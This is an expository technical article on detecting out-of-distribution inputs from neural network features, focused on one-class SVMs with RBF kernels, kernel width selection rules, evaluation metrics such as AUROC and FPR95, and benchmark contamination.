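# One-class SVM and Mahalanobis-distance scores on neural network features for detecting novel inputs

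## Novel inputs, network features and how detectors are measured

Out-of-distribution detection, or novelty detection, means recognising when an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than the model's training data. Inputs from the same source are in-distribution (ID), while inputs from another source, such as a class absent from training, are out-of-distribution (OOD), or novel. A classifier produces an answer for every input, even when none of its possible answers is right. A detector can flag novel inputs so that a person takes over or the system withholds the prediction. Two detection methods that predate modern deep learning can run on the internal feature vectors of a trained neural network. The one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around normal examples, and the Mahalanobis score measures distance from class means, scaled by a covariance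 matrix.

### Ten classes and an eleventh object

Suppose a network sorts small photographs into ten classes: aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. These are the classes of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. Someone then gives the network a photograph of an apple.

The final layer computes ten numbers, the logits z₁ to z₁₀, and the softmax function turns them into shares: pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The shares add up to 1, and none of them stands for "something else". They depend only on the differences between logits. If the other nine logits are equal and the frog logit is 5 higher, the frog share is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9), or 94%. A difference of 3 gives 69%. An apple's green, rounded shape might be enough to produce such a difference, because training pushed the frog logit down only on pictures of the other nine classes,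 none of which showed an apple.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed the high values to the fast growth of the exponential. Their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence (the largest softmax share) of 91%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for networks of ReLU units, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. An input multiplied by a growing factor eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the gaps between logits grow linearly with the factor, so for almost every starting input the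 confidence tends to 1.

Pixel values are bounded, so nobody can scale a photograph without limit, and the theorem alone does not explain the apple. Hein and colleagues' measurements are closer to that case. Their CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred other classes, and 0.80 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Confidence drops on novel inputs, but not very far. The usual baseline detector, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, relies on that drop by flagging an input whose largest softmax share is low.

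### Penultimate-layer features

A classifier of this kind consists of an encoder h and a linear head g, in the notation of *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025). The encoder turns an image x into a vector h(x) of D numbers, the penultimate-layer features. The head multiplies that vector by a matrix W with one row per class and adds a constant to each result, which gives the logits. D was 512 in the experiments in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018). It is 1,024 for SwinV2-B, an image transformer examined in *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), and 2,048 for ResNet-50, a convolutional network common in ImageNet research.

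Linear algebra gives one reason to fit a detector to h(x) instead of the softmax output. With ten classes and 512 features, W has ten rows, so h(x) can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. If the apple differs from a frog mainly along those directions, the softmax output shows little or none of the difference, while a detector fitted to the full vector can respond to it. Lee and colleagues similarly argued that the output space is "label-overfitted" and that abnormal inputs stand out better among the features. Detection is still not guaranteed, because if the encoder maps the apple and some frog to the same point, no detector on these features can tell them apart. The penultimate layer is the most common choice, but detectors can also use earlier layers.

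### Fitting, scoring and the threshold

The procedure is much the same for any detector. An engineer freezes the network's weights, runs the training images through the encoder and stores the resulting vectors. For CIFAR-10 and D = 512, these form a table of 50,000 rows and 512 columns, from which the engineer computes the detector's parameters. For a new image, the encoder computes its vector, the detector turns that vector into a score S(x), and the system raises an alarm if S(x) reaches a threshold λ. Here a larger score always means a more novel input, although many papers give ID inputs the larger score.

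Researchers call such a detector post-hoc because it doesn't change the trained network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) also requires that calibration not rely on OOD samples. Post-hoc detectors are practical because, as Müller and Hein observe, the quality of the best networks often comes from pretraining on large datasets, some of them private, so retraining a network to add a detector is seldom feasible.

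The threshold should be set on ID data that was not used to train the network or fit the detector. Training pulls the feature vectors of each class together, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that this tightening, called neural collapse, often occurs on the training set but not on the test set. New ID images then lie further from the fitted centres than the training images do. A threshold that accepts 95% of the training vectors might accept only 85% of new ID images, which would triple the planned number of false alarms. A larger held-out set also gives a more precise estimate of the acceptance rate. The sampling error is about 2 percentage points with 100 images and about 0.7 with 1,000.

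### Three uses of labels

The words "supervised" and "unsupervised" cause trouble in this field, because labels can enter at three separate places.

The network can be trained with class labels, as the CIFAR-10 classifier above was, or on unlabelled images. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) applied the same nearest-neighbour detector to encoders trained with and without labels, and found that detection was usually better with labels.

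Fitting the detector can also require class labels. Computing separate mean vectors for frogs and trucks requires knowing which training vectors belong to each class. A detector with a single mean for all the data doesn't need labels, and neither does a one-class SVM, even when the network that produces the features was trained on labelled images.

Finally, developers use examples labelled as novel to tune a detector's settings. In 2018, Lee and colleagues tuned theirs with 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the dataset they then tested on. They also tried tuning with no real novel images, only ID images and copies altered to fool the network. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, this second method reduced the share of SVHN images flagged from 91.9% to 41.9%, so much of the higher figure came from tuning on images from the test dataset.

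Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark suite, prevented tuning on the novel test classes by requiring novel images for tuning to come from other classes. This rule leaves open which images to use, and Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that changing the tuning set could change the ranking of detectors. They propose retraining the network without some of its training classes and treating those classes as novel for tuning. Retraining is necessary because the supposedly novel classes would otherwise remain in the data that define normal. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes evaluations that make this mistake by relabelling a class as "OOD" after the network has trained on it, so the score reflects the mistake as much as the detector.

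From here on, a "supervised" detector is one whose fitting used class labels, unless a sentence says otherwise.

### AUROC and FPR95

Plain accuracy is a poor measure for detectors. If one input in a hundred is novel, a detector that never flags an input is right 99% of the time. Researchers mostly report two other numbers.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random novel input scores as more novel than a random ID input. Chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) defines FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so a lower value is better.

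In a small example of both measures, 20 held-out ID images have novelty scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. Ten apples have scores of 8.5, 12.5, 16.5 and 18.5, and the other six all score above 20. A threshold of 19.5 accepts 19 of the 20 ID images, which is 95%. It also accepts four of the ten apples, so FPR95 is 40%. AUROC is the share of the 200 possible pairs of an apple and an ID image in which the apple scores higher. The four low-scoring apples score higher than 8, 12, 16 and 18 ID images, and the other six score higher than all 20, which makes 174 pairs, or 87%.

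A detector with a respectable AUROC can still miss many novel inputs. For the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Hein and colleagues measured an AUROC of 85.6% and an FPR95 of 71.5%.

FPR95 is easy to misread because its "positives" are ID inputs, so a false positive is a novel input that the detector fails to flag. The share of alarms that are false is a different quantity and, unlike FPR95, depends on how common novel inputs are. If the detector from the example, whose FPR95 is 40%, runs on 10,000 images of which 100 are novel, it flags 5% of the 9,900 ID images, which is 495, and 60 of the novel ones, so 89% of its alarms are false. If half the images were novel, it would flag 250 ID and 3,000 novel images, and about 8% of its alarms would be false.

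Papers also define FPR95 differently, which makes their results harder to compare. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, calls OOD inputs the positive class but sets the threshold where 95% of ID data is correctly classified. Zhang and colleagues also call OOD positive, but define the measure as the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. Read literally, that is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of novel ones. In the apple example, the detector would have to catch all ten apples and would also flag 12 of the 20 ID images, giving an FPR95 of 60% instead of 40%. *RankOOD* (2025) lists the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets at an AUROC of 88.0% and an FPR95 of 48.2%. The AUROC is identical to Zhang and colleagues' figure, so the FPR95 probably follows their convention too, and it would be rash to compare it with the 71.5% above.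 AUROC is the same whichever class counts as positive, so it is safer to compare across papers.

### Near and far, and the usual test sets

How hard the task is depends on what the novel inputs look like. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, call inputs far-OOD when they differ greatly from the training data in meaning and style, and near-OOD when they are semantically similar to it. Three pairs of datasets recur throughout the literature, with the ID set named first:

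- CIFAR-10 against SVHN is the customary far-OOD test, everyday objects and animals against house numbers.
- CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 is a near-OOD test, and since both datasets are subsets of one larger image collection, little apart from the classes themselves separates them.
- ImageNet against NINCO is a near-OOD test at a larger scale, with 1,000 ID classes and a set of novel photographs that people have checked one by one.

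The line between near-OOD and far-OOD is not sharp. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured distances between datasets with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, SVHN fell in a middle group for the CIFAR datasets. ImageNet's classes are too varied to sort by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them, and "near" there means little more than hard to detect. A given detector also does not always do better on far-OOD data. The softmax baseline of Hein and colleagues had an AUROC of 85.0% on SVHN, no better than its 85.6% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the same baseline did clearly better on far-OOD sets. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) tested it on three standard classifiers and reported AUROCs of 74 to 77% on near-OOD sets and 85 to 86% on far-OOD sets.

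Some of that difficulty has come from faulty test data. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) checked 400 random images from each of the popular "novel" sets for ImageNet and found objects from ImageNet's own classes in 59.5% of those from Places and 57.0% of those from Species. The evaluation counts an error whenever a detector correctly accepts such an image. On Species, a perfect detector that accepted 95% of ID images would still have an FPR95 of about 54%. The contamination also distorts comparisons, because better detectors recognise more of the ImageNet objects. After they removed the contaminated images, the false positive rate on Species fell by 33.2% for a Mahalanobis detector and by 25.6% for softmax confidence.

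Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) to fix this. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they inspected each image for ImageNet objects. The older sets are still in use. OpenOOD's near-OOD group for ImageNet pairs NINCO with SSB-hard, in which they found 41.6% ID images, so near-OOD averages from that suite, including the 74 to 77% above, should be treated with some caution. Detection also varies widely between NINCO classes, which an average doesn't show. The best detector in the 2023 study, a Mahalanobis score on a vision transformer, still accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seal images, which the classifier often took for sea lions, and 84% of doughnut images, which it confused with bagels.

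ImageNet's validation set also contains out-of-distribution images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined validation images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to a class, and confirmed that 655 of them show something outside the 1,000 classes. These images made a harder test set than any of the usual ones, and no combination of classifier and detector got FPR95 below 51%. They also affect every ImageNet result because they are counted as ID. They make up only 1.3% of the validation set, but a threshold that accepts 95% of its 50,000 images rejects just 2,500, so about a quarter of a perfect detector's supposed false alarms would be correct.

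## One-class SVM with an RBF kernel

The one-class SVM finds a region that holds most of the training vectors and flags anything outside it. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, a 1999 Microsoft Research report by Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, introduced the method, and Schölkopf et al. (2001) is the journal article of the same title. The "support" of a distribution is the part of the space where its data can occur. Finding it is easier than estimating how dense the data are at every point. On this point, *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, a shorter conference paper by Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, cites the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that one should never solve a more general problem than the one at hand.

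### Separating the data from the origin

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two vectors are. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also known as the Gaussian kernel, is

k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²),

where ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary distance between x and y. Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster when γ is large. Many papers write the same kernel with a width s, as exp(−‖x − y‖²/2s²). Then γ = 1/(2s²), so a large γ means a narrow kernel.

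There is a map Φ into a space with infinitely many dimensions such that the RBF kernel k(x, y) equals the dot product Φ(x)·Φ(y). The algorithm needs only these dot products, so it never has to compute Φ. Every mapped point lies on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin because k(x, x) = 1, and any two mapped points are less than 90 degrees apart because k(x, y) is always positive. A hyperplane (the flat surface of points z where w·z = ρ, for some vector w and number ρ) can therefore always separate the mapped data from the origin.

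Of all such hyperplanes, the algorithm looks for the one furthest from the origin, which cuts off the smallest piece of the sphere that still holds the data. The distance from the origin is ρ/‖w‖. For ℓ training points, the optimisation problem, known as the primal, is:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/νℓ) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which point i falls short of the hyperplane. Without slack, one stray vector could move the hyperplane towards the origin and enlarge the region. With slack, the algorithm can leave that vector outside and incur a penalty, whose size depends on ν, a setting between 0 and 1. Vapnik and a colleague had tried separating data from the origin in 1963, but with flat boundaries in the original space and no allowance for outliers. Schölkopf and colleagues suspected that these two limits were why the idea went unused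 for more than three decades.

To solve the primal, attach a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to the first constraint of each point and βᵢ ≥ 0 to the second, and set the derivatives to zero. The derivative with respect to w gives w = Σᵢ αᵢΦ(xᵢ). The derivative with respect to ρ gives Σᵢ αᵢ = 1. The derivative with respect to ξᵢ gives αᵢ + βᵢ = 1/(νℓ), so αᵢ cannot exceed 1/(νℓ). Substituting these back leaves the dual problem:

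minimise ½ Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νℓ) and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1.

Φ no longer appears, and the unknowns are now one weight per training point. The sum is a weighted average of the similarity between pairs of training points. Minimizing it puts the weight on points that are unlike each other, which tend to be at the edge of the data. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

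For a new vector x, the detector computes the weighted similarity g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, x) and accepts x if g(x) − ρ is zero or more. The novelty score is S(x) = ρ − g(x), where larger scores mean more novel inputs. Most training points well inside the region have a weight of zero and do not affect g. The points with positive weight are the support vectors. A support vector whose weight is below the cap of 1/(νℓ) lies exactly on the boundary, where g equals ρ. Any training point outside the boundary has a weight equal to the cap.

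### Three points on a line

Take a single feature with three training values, −1, 0 and 1, and set ν = 0.1 and γ = 1. Neighbouring points have a similarity of e⁻¹ = 0.368, and the outer two of e⁻⁴ = 0.018. The cap on each weight is 1/(0.1 × 3) = 3.33, which never comes into play because the weights add up to 1. By symmetry the weights are a, b and a, with 2a + b = 1. If all three points lie on the boundary, then g(1) = g(0), or

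1.018a + 0.368b = 0.736a + b.

The solution is a = 0.409 and b = 0.183, and either side of the equation then gives ρ = 0.483.

A new value of 0.5 is 1.5 away from the first training point and 0.5 away from the others. Its weighted similarity g is 0.409 × 0.105 + 0.183 × 0.779 + 0.409 × 0.779 = 0.504, which is above ρ, so the detector accepts the value. For a new value of 3, g is 0.0075, so the detector rejects it.

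The detector accepts only values from −1 to 1. It would flag even 1.01 as novel, which seems strict for a detector fitted to three examples.

### What ν controls

Because the weights are capped and add up to 1, ν is an upper bound on the share of training vectors outside the region and a lower bound on the share that are support vectors, meaning those with nonzero weight. For example, with 10,000 training vectors and ν = 0.05, the cap is 1/(0.05 × 10,000) = 0.002. Every vector outside the region has a weight of 0.002, so at most 500 can be outside. At least 500 must have nonzero weight, because the weights of fewer vectors could not add up to 1. Schölkopf and colleagues also proved that, for smooth distributions and kernels such as the RBF, both shares approach ν as the training set grows.

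With three training points and ν = 0.1, at most 0.3 points can be outside, so none are. Raising ν to 0.9 lowers the cap on each point's weight to 0.370. Both outer points reach the cap and end up outside, and the accepted region shrinks to a short interval around 0. Two thirds of the points are now outside, which is within the 90% bound. The documentation of scikit-learn's *OneClassSVM*, a widely used implementation, has a similar toy example with the numbers 0, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 and 1. At the library's default of ν = 0.5, the fitted detector rejects 0 and 1, or 40% of its training data. A detector trained on images with this default can likewise reject up to half of its training images.

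The bound holds for the training points, but not necessarily for new ID inputs at a given sample size. Schölkopf and colleagues separately bounded the probability that a new point from the same source falls outside a slightly enlarged region. They therefore advised replacing the threshold ρ with ηρ for some η below 1, but gave no rule for choosing η. In the three-point example, η = 0.9 widens the accepted interval to about ±1.2. With network features, it is simpler to ignore ρ and set the threshold on held-out ID data, as for any other detector.

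At ν = 1 the cap on each weight is 1/ℓ, so the weights can add up to 1 only if every one equals 1/ℓ. The score is then the average similarity to all training points. Apart from a constant factor, this is a kernel density estimate, the standard way to estimate a density by placing a small bump on each data point and adding the bumps up. For training points −1, 0 and 1 with γ = 1, the score is 0.579 at the middle point and 0.462 at the outer ones. So ν affects both the number of outliers and how many training points the score depends on, from a few at the edge when ν is low to nearly the whole training set when it is high.

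Schölkopf and colleagues also tested the method on real data, the 2,007 test images from a US Postal Service collection of handwritten digits. They set ν to 5% and used the usual kernel width for classifiers on these data, γ = 1/128 for images of 256 pixels. They appended ten numbers encoding the class label to each image so that the detector could find mislabelled digits, since a normal 4 labelled as a 9 is unusual only together with its label. They then fitted the detector to the test set itself and listed the 20 images with the lowest scores, most of which were odd or mislabelled digits. The experiment shows that the ranking makes sense to a person looking at the images, but it doesn't test detection of inputs from another source.

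### The same detector as an enclosing ball

Support vector data description (SVDD), due to David Tax and Robert Duin, starts from a different picture. It looks for the smallest ball that holds most of the data. Chaudhuri, Kakde and colleagues (2017), in *The Mean and Median Criterion for Automatic Kernel Bandwidth Selection*, give the kernel version, which places the ball in the mapped space. With centre c, radius R and expected outlier share f, the problem is to minimise R² + (1/fℓ) Σᵢ ξᵢ subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0. Its dual is:

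maximise Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(fℓ) and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1.

If the kernel depends only on x − y, then k(x, x) is the same number for every x. For the RBF kernel it is 1, so the first sum is always 1. What remains is to minimise the second sum, and with f = ν that is exactly the one-class SVM's dual. The weights are therefore identical. The squared distance of a new point from the centre is

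‖Φ(x) − c‖² = 1 − 2g(x) + Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ),

which falls whenever g(x) rises, so both detectors rank all inputs in the same order and accept the same ones. In the three-point example at γ = 1, the squared radius is 0.517. The value 0.5 has a squared distance of 0.476 from the centre and is inside the ball, while 3 has a squared distance of 1.468 and is outside.

With an RBF kernel, the mapped points all lie on the unit sphere, and a ball and a hyperplane can cut off the same cap. With a linear kernel, k(x, x) is the squared length of x and varies from point to point, so the one-class SVM and SVDD differ. Deep SVDD also uses a ball, and trains a network to pull normal data together. Because the two methods are equivalent for the RBF kernel, results about the kernel width of SVDD also apply to the one-class SVM, as *The Trace Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data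 Description* (2018) points out. Most published rules for choosing the width come from the SVDD literature.

### Narrow and wide kernels

In the three-point example, changing γ while keeping ν at 0.1 gives quite different detectors:

| γ | Weights on −1, 0 and 1 | ρ | g(0.5) | g(3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.500, 0, 0.500 | 0.651 | 0.718, accepted | 0.155, rejected |
| 1 | 0.409, 0.183, 0.409 | 0.483 | 0.504, accepted | 0.008, rejected |
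| 5 | 0.334, 0.332, 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.191, rejected | below 0.001, rejected |

At γ = 5 the detector rejects 0.5, a value halfway between two training points. It begins rejecting this value at about γ = 2.1. The region accepted at γ = 5 consists of the point 0 and two intervals, each about 0.014 wide, just inside −1 and 1. When the kernel is this narrow, each training point is similar only to itself and the matrix of similarities approaches the identity matrix. All weights then approach 1/ℓ, and so does ρ. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that every training point becomes a support vector and describe this as severe overfitting.

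When the kernel is narrow, the nearest training points supply almost all of g(x) for a new point, because the exponential makes the other terms negligible. As γ grows, −ln g(x)/γ tends to the squared distance from x to the nearest training point. For example, at γ = 5 and x = 3 it is 4.2, while the nearest training point is at 1, so the squared distance is 4. The detector then ranks inputs much as a nearest-neighbour detector would, and nearest-neighbour detectors on network features can work well. An overly large γ therefore makes the built-in threshold unusable long before it spoils the ranking. AUROC could stay high while the detector, used as fitted, rejected nearly every new ID image. Resetting the threshold on held-out data would fix this unless the similarities were too small for the computer to represent. In single precision, anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ is stored as zero, so all distant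 inputs get the same score.

At the other extreme, γ‖x − xᵢ‖² is small for all the points involved, and the first-order expansion of the exponential is accurate: exp(−u) ≈ 1 − u. Then

g(x) ≈ 1 − γ Σᵢ αᵢ‖x − xᵢ‖².

Let c = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ be the weighted centre of the training points, now in the original space. Writing x − xᵢ as (x − c) + (c − xᵢ) and multiplying out, the cross terms cancel, which leaves

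g(x) ≈ 1 − γ(‖x − c‖² + V), with V = Σᵢ αᵢ‖xᵢ − c‖².

V does not depend on x, so the detector ranks inputs by Euclidean distance from c. The accepted region is a ball, and the kernel no longer lets it take other shapes. At γ = 0.01 with weights of 0.5 on −1 and 1, the formula gives g(3) ≈ 0.900, and the exact value is 0.906. At γ = 0.3 it would give −2 instead of 0.155, because the kernel is too narrow for the approximation to hold at x = 3.

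Under the same expansion, the sum that the dual minimises becomes 1 − 2γV, so the algorithm maximises V by putting weight on the outermost points. When ν is small, c is the centre of the smallest ball around the training data, and a few extreme vectors determine it. When ν is close to 1, the weights are nearly equal and c is close to the ordinary mean.

The row for γ = 0.3 starts to show this. Only the outer points remain support vectors, as happens for any γ below about 0.61. Deleting the middle point, 0, from the training data would leave the detector unchanged, and 0 would still get the highest score. This is harmless with three points on a line, but a network trained on ten classes tends to produce ten clusters of feature vectors with little between them, and a wide kernel gives its highest score to the empty space in the middle. A novel image whose features landed there would score as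 more normal than most images of frogs, a class the network was trained on.

Schölkopf and colleagues illustrated the effect of the kernel width on a small two-dimensional dataset with a few stray points in one corner. They kept ν at 0.5 and changed γ. With γ = 2, the stray points had almost no influence on the region. With γ = 10, the algorithm analysed the data at a finer scale and treated the stray points as meaningful. Which points count as outliers therefore depends on γ as well as ν.

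L2 normalisation changes what the kernel measures. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2cos θ, and the kernel becomes

k(x, y) = exp(−2γ(1 − cos θ)).

When feature vectors are normalised to unit length, the squared distance between two of them depends only on the angle between them. It cannot exceed 4, or 2 if the features are never negative, as after a ReLU layer. At γ = 1, two vectors at a right angle have an RBF similarity of 0.135, whatever the network or the number of features. Normalisation thus gives γ a comparable meaning across networks, but it discards any information in the vectors' lengths.

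### Why high dimensions make γ hard to set

In two dimensions, a data point is very close to some points and far from others. An RBF kernel of moderate width gives the close points a similarity near 1 and the distant points a similarity near 0, so the region the SVM learns can follow the shape of the data. With many features, the distances between points become nearly equal, and so do the similarities.

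If the D features are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, the squared distance between two random vectors has a mean of 2D and a standard deviation of √(8D). This is 4 ± 4 for D = 2, 1,024 ± 64 for D = 512, and 8,192 ± 181 for D = 4,096, so the standard deviation falls from 100% of the mean to about 6% and then 2%. With 512 features, a typical pair has a similarity of 0.90 at γ = 0.0001 and 0.00004 at γ = 0.01. Because the distances vary so little, this 100-fold increase in γ changes nearly all pairs from similar to dissimilar. At an intermediate value of γ = 1/512, most pairs still have nearly the same similarity, between 0.10 and 0.18.

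Independent features are the worst case. A trained network's features are correlated, so their effective number of dimensions is well below D. Much of their variation lies along the directions that separate the classes, so distances within a class can differ a lot from distances between classes. The RBF kernel still weighs every direction equally unless the features are rescaled or whitened first, so small amounts of noise in many directions can together outweigh the few directions that matter.

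The right γ also depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying all features by 10 multiplies squared distances by 100, so γ must be divided by 100 to give the same detector. A value that worked for one network therefore can't be assumed to work for another, or even for a different layer of the same network.

### Rules for choosing γ

A one-class SVM learns only from normal examples, so most rules for choosing γ use only the training vectors. scikit-learn offers two such rules. The "auto" option sets γ = 1/D. The "scale" option, which became the default in version 0.22, sets γ = 1/(D × v), where v is the variance of all entries in the feature table taken together. *H-Alpha Anomalyzer* (2025), a study of anomaly detection in images of the Sun, describes both as popular.

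"Auto" ignores the features' units, so it makes sense only for standardised features. It works badly on L2-normalised vectors. With D = 512, the exponent never exceeds 4/512, so all similarities lie between 0.992 and 1 and the detector reduces to distance from a centre. "Scale" adapts to the units. For unit-length vectors, D × v is at most 1, so γ is at least 1 and the kernel still distinguishes near points from distant ones to some degree.

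Another common rule sets γ from the median distance between training points. In the version that Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute to Charu Aggarwal, γ is 1 divided by the squared median, so a pair of points at the median distance has a similarity of e⁻¹, or about 0.37. They tested it on five two-dimensional datasets, including one shaped like a banana, one shaped like a star and one made of three separate clusters. In two dimensions they could see whether the accepted region matched the data, and the rule did poorly on all five datasets.

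Their own proposal, the mean criterion, starts from the danger of a kernel that is too narrow. They require the similarity matrix to differ from the identity matrix by at least a small relative amount δ, and derive a width that guarantees it. In terms of γ, the rule is

γ = ln((ℓ − 1)/δ²) / (2M),

where M is the mean squared distance between pairs of training points. They show that M is 2ℓ/(ℓ − 1) times the sum of the feature variances, so a single pass through the table is enough to compute it. They recommend δ = √2 × 10⁻⁶, a value that they found to work in most cases but did not derive.

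The rules' results differ more than one might expect. The table below shows them for the three-point example and for 10,000 vectors of 512 independent standard normal features. The last column gives the similarity of a typical pair of the 10,000 vectors.

| Rule | γ for −1, 0, 1 | γ for 512 features | Typical similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "auto" | 1 | 0.0020 | 0.14 |
| "scale" | 1.5 | 0.0020 | 0.14 |
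| Median distance | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.37 |
| Mean criterion | 6.9 | 0.018 | 0.00000001 |

In two dimensions, the mean criterion's narrow kernel helps because each point still has close neighbours, so the region fits the data closely. Chaudhuri and colleagues' plots show this, although on one dataset with four clusters the rule merged two nearby ones. With 512 independent features, no point has close neighbours, and the same formula gives a matrix that is nearly the identity. In the three-point example, the formula rejects 0.5. Chaudhuri and colleagues found the rule competitive on most of their test data, but they also called unsupervised tuning of the width "an extremely difficult problem" and expected the rule to fail on some kinds of data.

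A slower alternative is to choose the kernel width using the fitted detector. *Peak Criterion for Choosing Gaussian Kernel Bandwidth in Support Vector Data Description* (2016) proposes starting with a very narrow kernel, widening it step by step and solving the dual each time. The search stops at the first width s where the second derivative of the optimal objective with respect to s reaches zero. This rule separated the four clusters that the mean criterion merged, but it requires a complete fit for each width tried. The trace criterion of 2018 avoids repeated fits by using a low-rank approximation of the similarity matrix. *RBF Kernel Parameter Formula for Data Classification Methods* (2026) derives another closed-form γ, but for classifiers, where labelled examples of every class are available to check the result.

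Held-out ID data can show when any of these rules has set γ too high, but not when it has set γ too low. If γ is too high, the detector rejects a much larger fraction of held-out images than ν would suggest, such as 0.5 in the example at γ = 5. If γ is too low, the detector still accepts ID images at the planned rate, but the accepted region also includes empty space where novel inputs might fall.

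### Tuning on known novel inputs

The obvious way to find that lower limit is to collect some novel inputs and see which values of γ make the model reject them. *Generalized Reference Kernel With Negative Samples For Support Vector One-class Classification* (2025) calls tuning without such "negative" data a common challenge in the field, and avoids it by assuming that a few negative examples are available. The study fits the weights of a standard one-class SVM to normal examples only, and uses the negative examples to choose the kernel width and ν.

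A developer who tries many settings and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on certain novel classes has selected a detector for those classes. For any given settings, the weights αᵢ are fitted without novel examples, but the shape of the region depends on those examples through the choice of settings. The chosen settings will probably work well on later inputs that resemble the novel examples used for tuning, but may be no better than the defaults on inputs that differ in some other direction of the feature space. The AUROC from tuning can't reveal this, because it only measures how well the detector finds inputs like the novel ones already known.

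Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *NovelCraft*, took the opposite view of the trade-off. Their dataset consists of images seen by an artificial agent as it gathers materials and builds a pogo stick in a modified version of the video game Minecraft. In some episodes, unfamiliar objects appear, such as a jukebox or a block of TNT. Feeney and colleagues put five novel classes in the validation set, arguing that some examples of novelty are often available in practice, so not using them would be "a missed opportunity". None of those five classes appears in the test set, which rules out the crudest form of leakage, but nearly all the novel classes in both sets are objects from the same library, placed in the same game world. Success on the test set would therefore be evidence that a method can detect other objects of that kind, but little evidence that it can detect other kinds of novelty,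 such as images from a faulty camera.

Feeney and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on five normal classes. They scaled its 4,096 penultimate-layer features to lie between 0 and 1 and used them as input to the one-class SVM. They tried values of ν from 0.1 to 0.9 and nine values of γ, starting at 0.00001, and kept the combination with the highest validation AUROC. They repeated this search for two training sets, the basic NovelCraft set and NovelCraft+, which adds more than 125,000 images of the standard environment. They selected ν = 0.8 for both, with γ = 0.00001 for NovelCraft and about 0.0018 for NovelCraft+.

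The first γ is so small that the kernel gives almost the same similarity to every pair of vectors. Two vectors with 4,096 entries between 0 and 1 have a squared distance of at most 4,096, so the exponent is at most 0.041 and no similarity is below about 0.96. To first order, this detector therefore measures Euclidean distance from a weighted centre. An even smaller γ would have left the ranking almost unchanged, so the search did not need to go further, as it often does when the chosen value is the smallest on the grid. scikit-learn's "auto" rule would have given 0.00024, about 24 times as much.

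The γ for NovelCraft+ is nearly 180 times as large. At that width, similarities could in principle fall as low as 0.0007, so the kernel can respond to more than the distance from one centre. The best width may depend that much on the training data, which changed both the fine-tuned network and the sample used to fit the SVM. Alternatively, AUROC may vary so little across the grid that chance determined which γ scored highest. The second explanation seems more likely, because both detectors had test AUROCs of about 58%.

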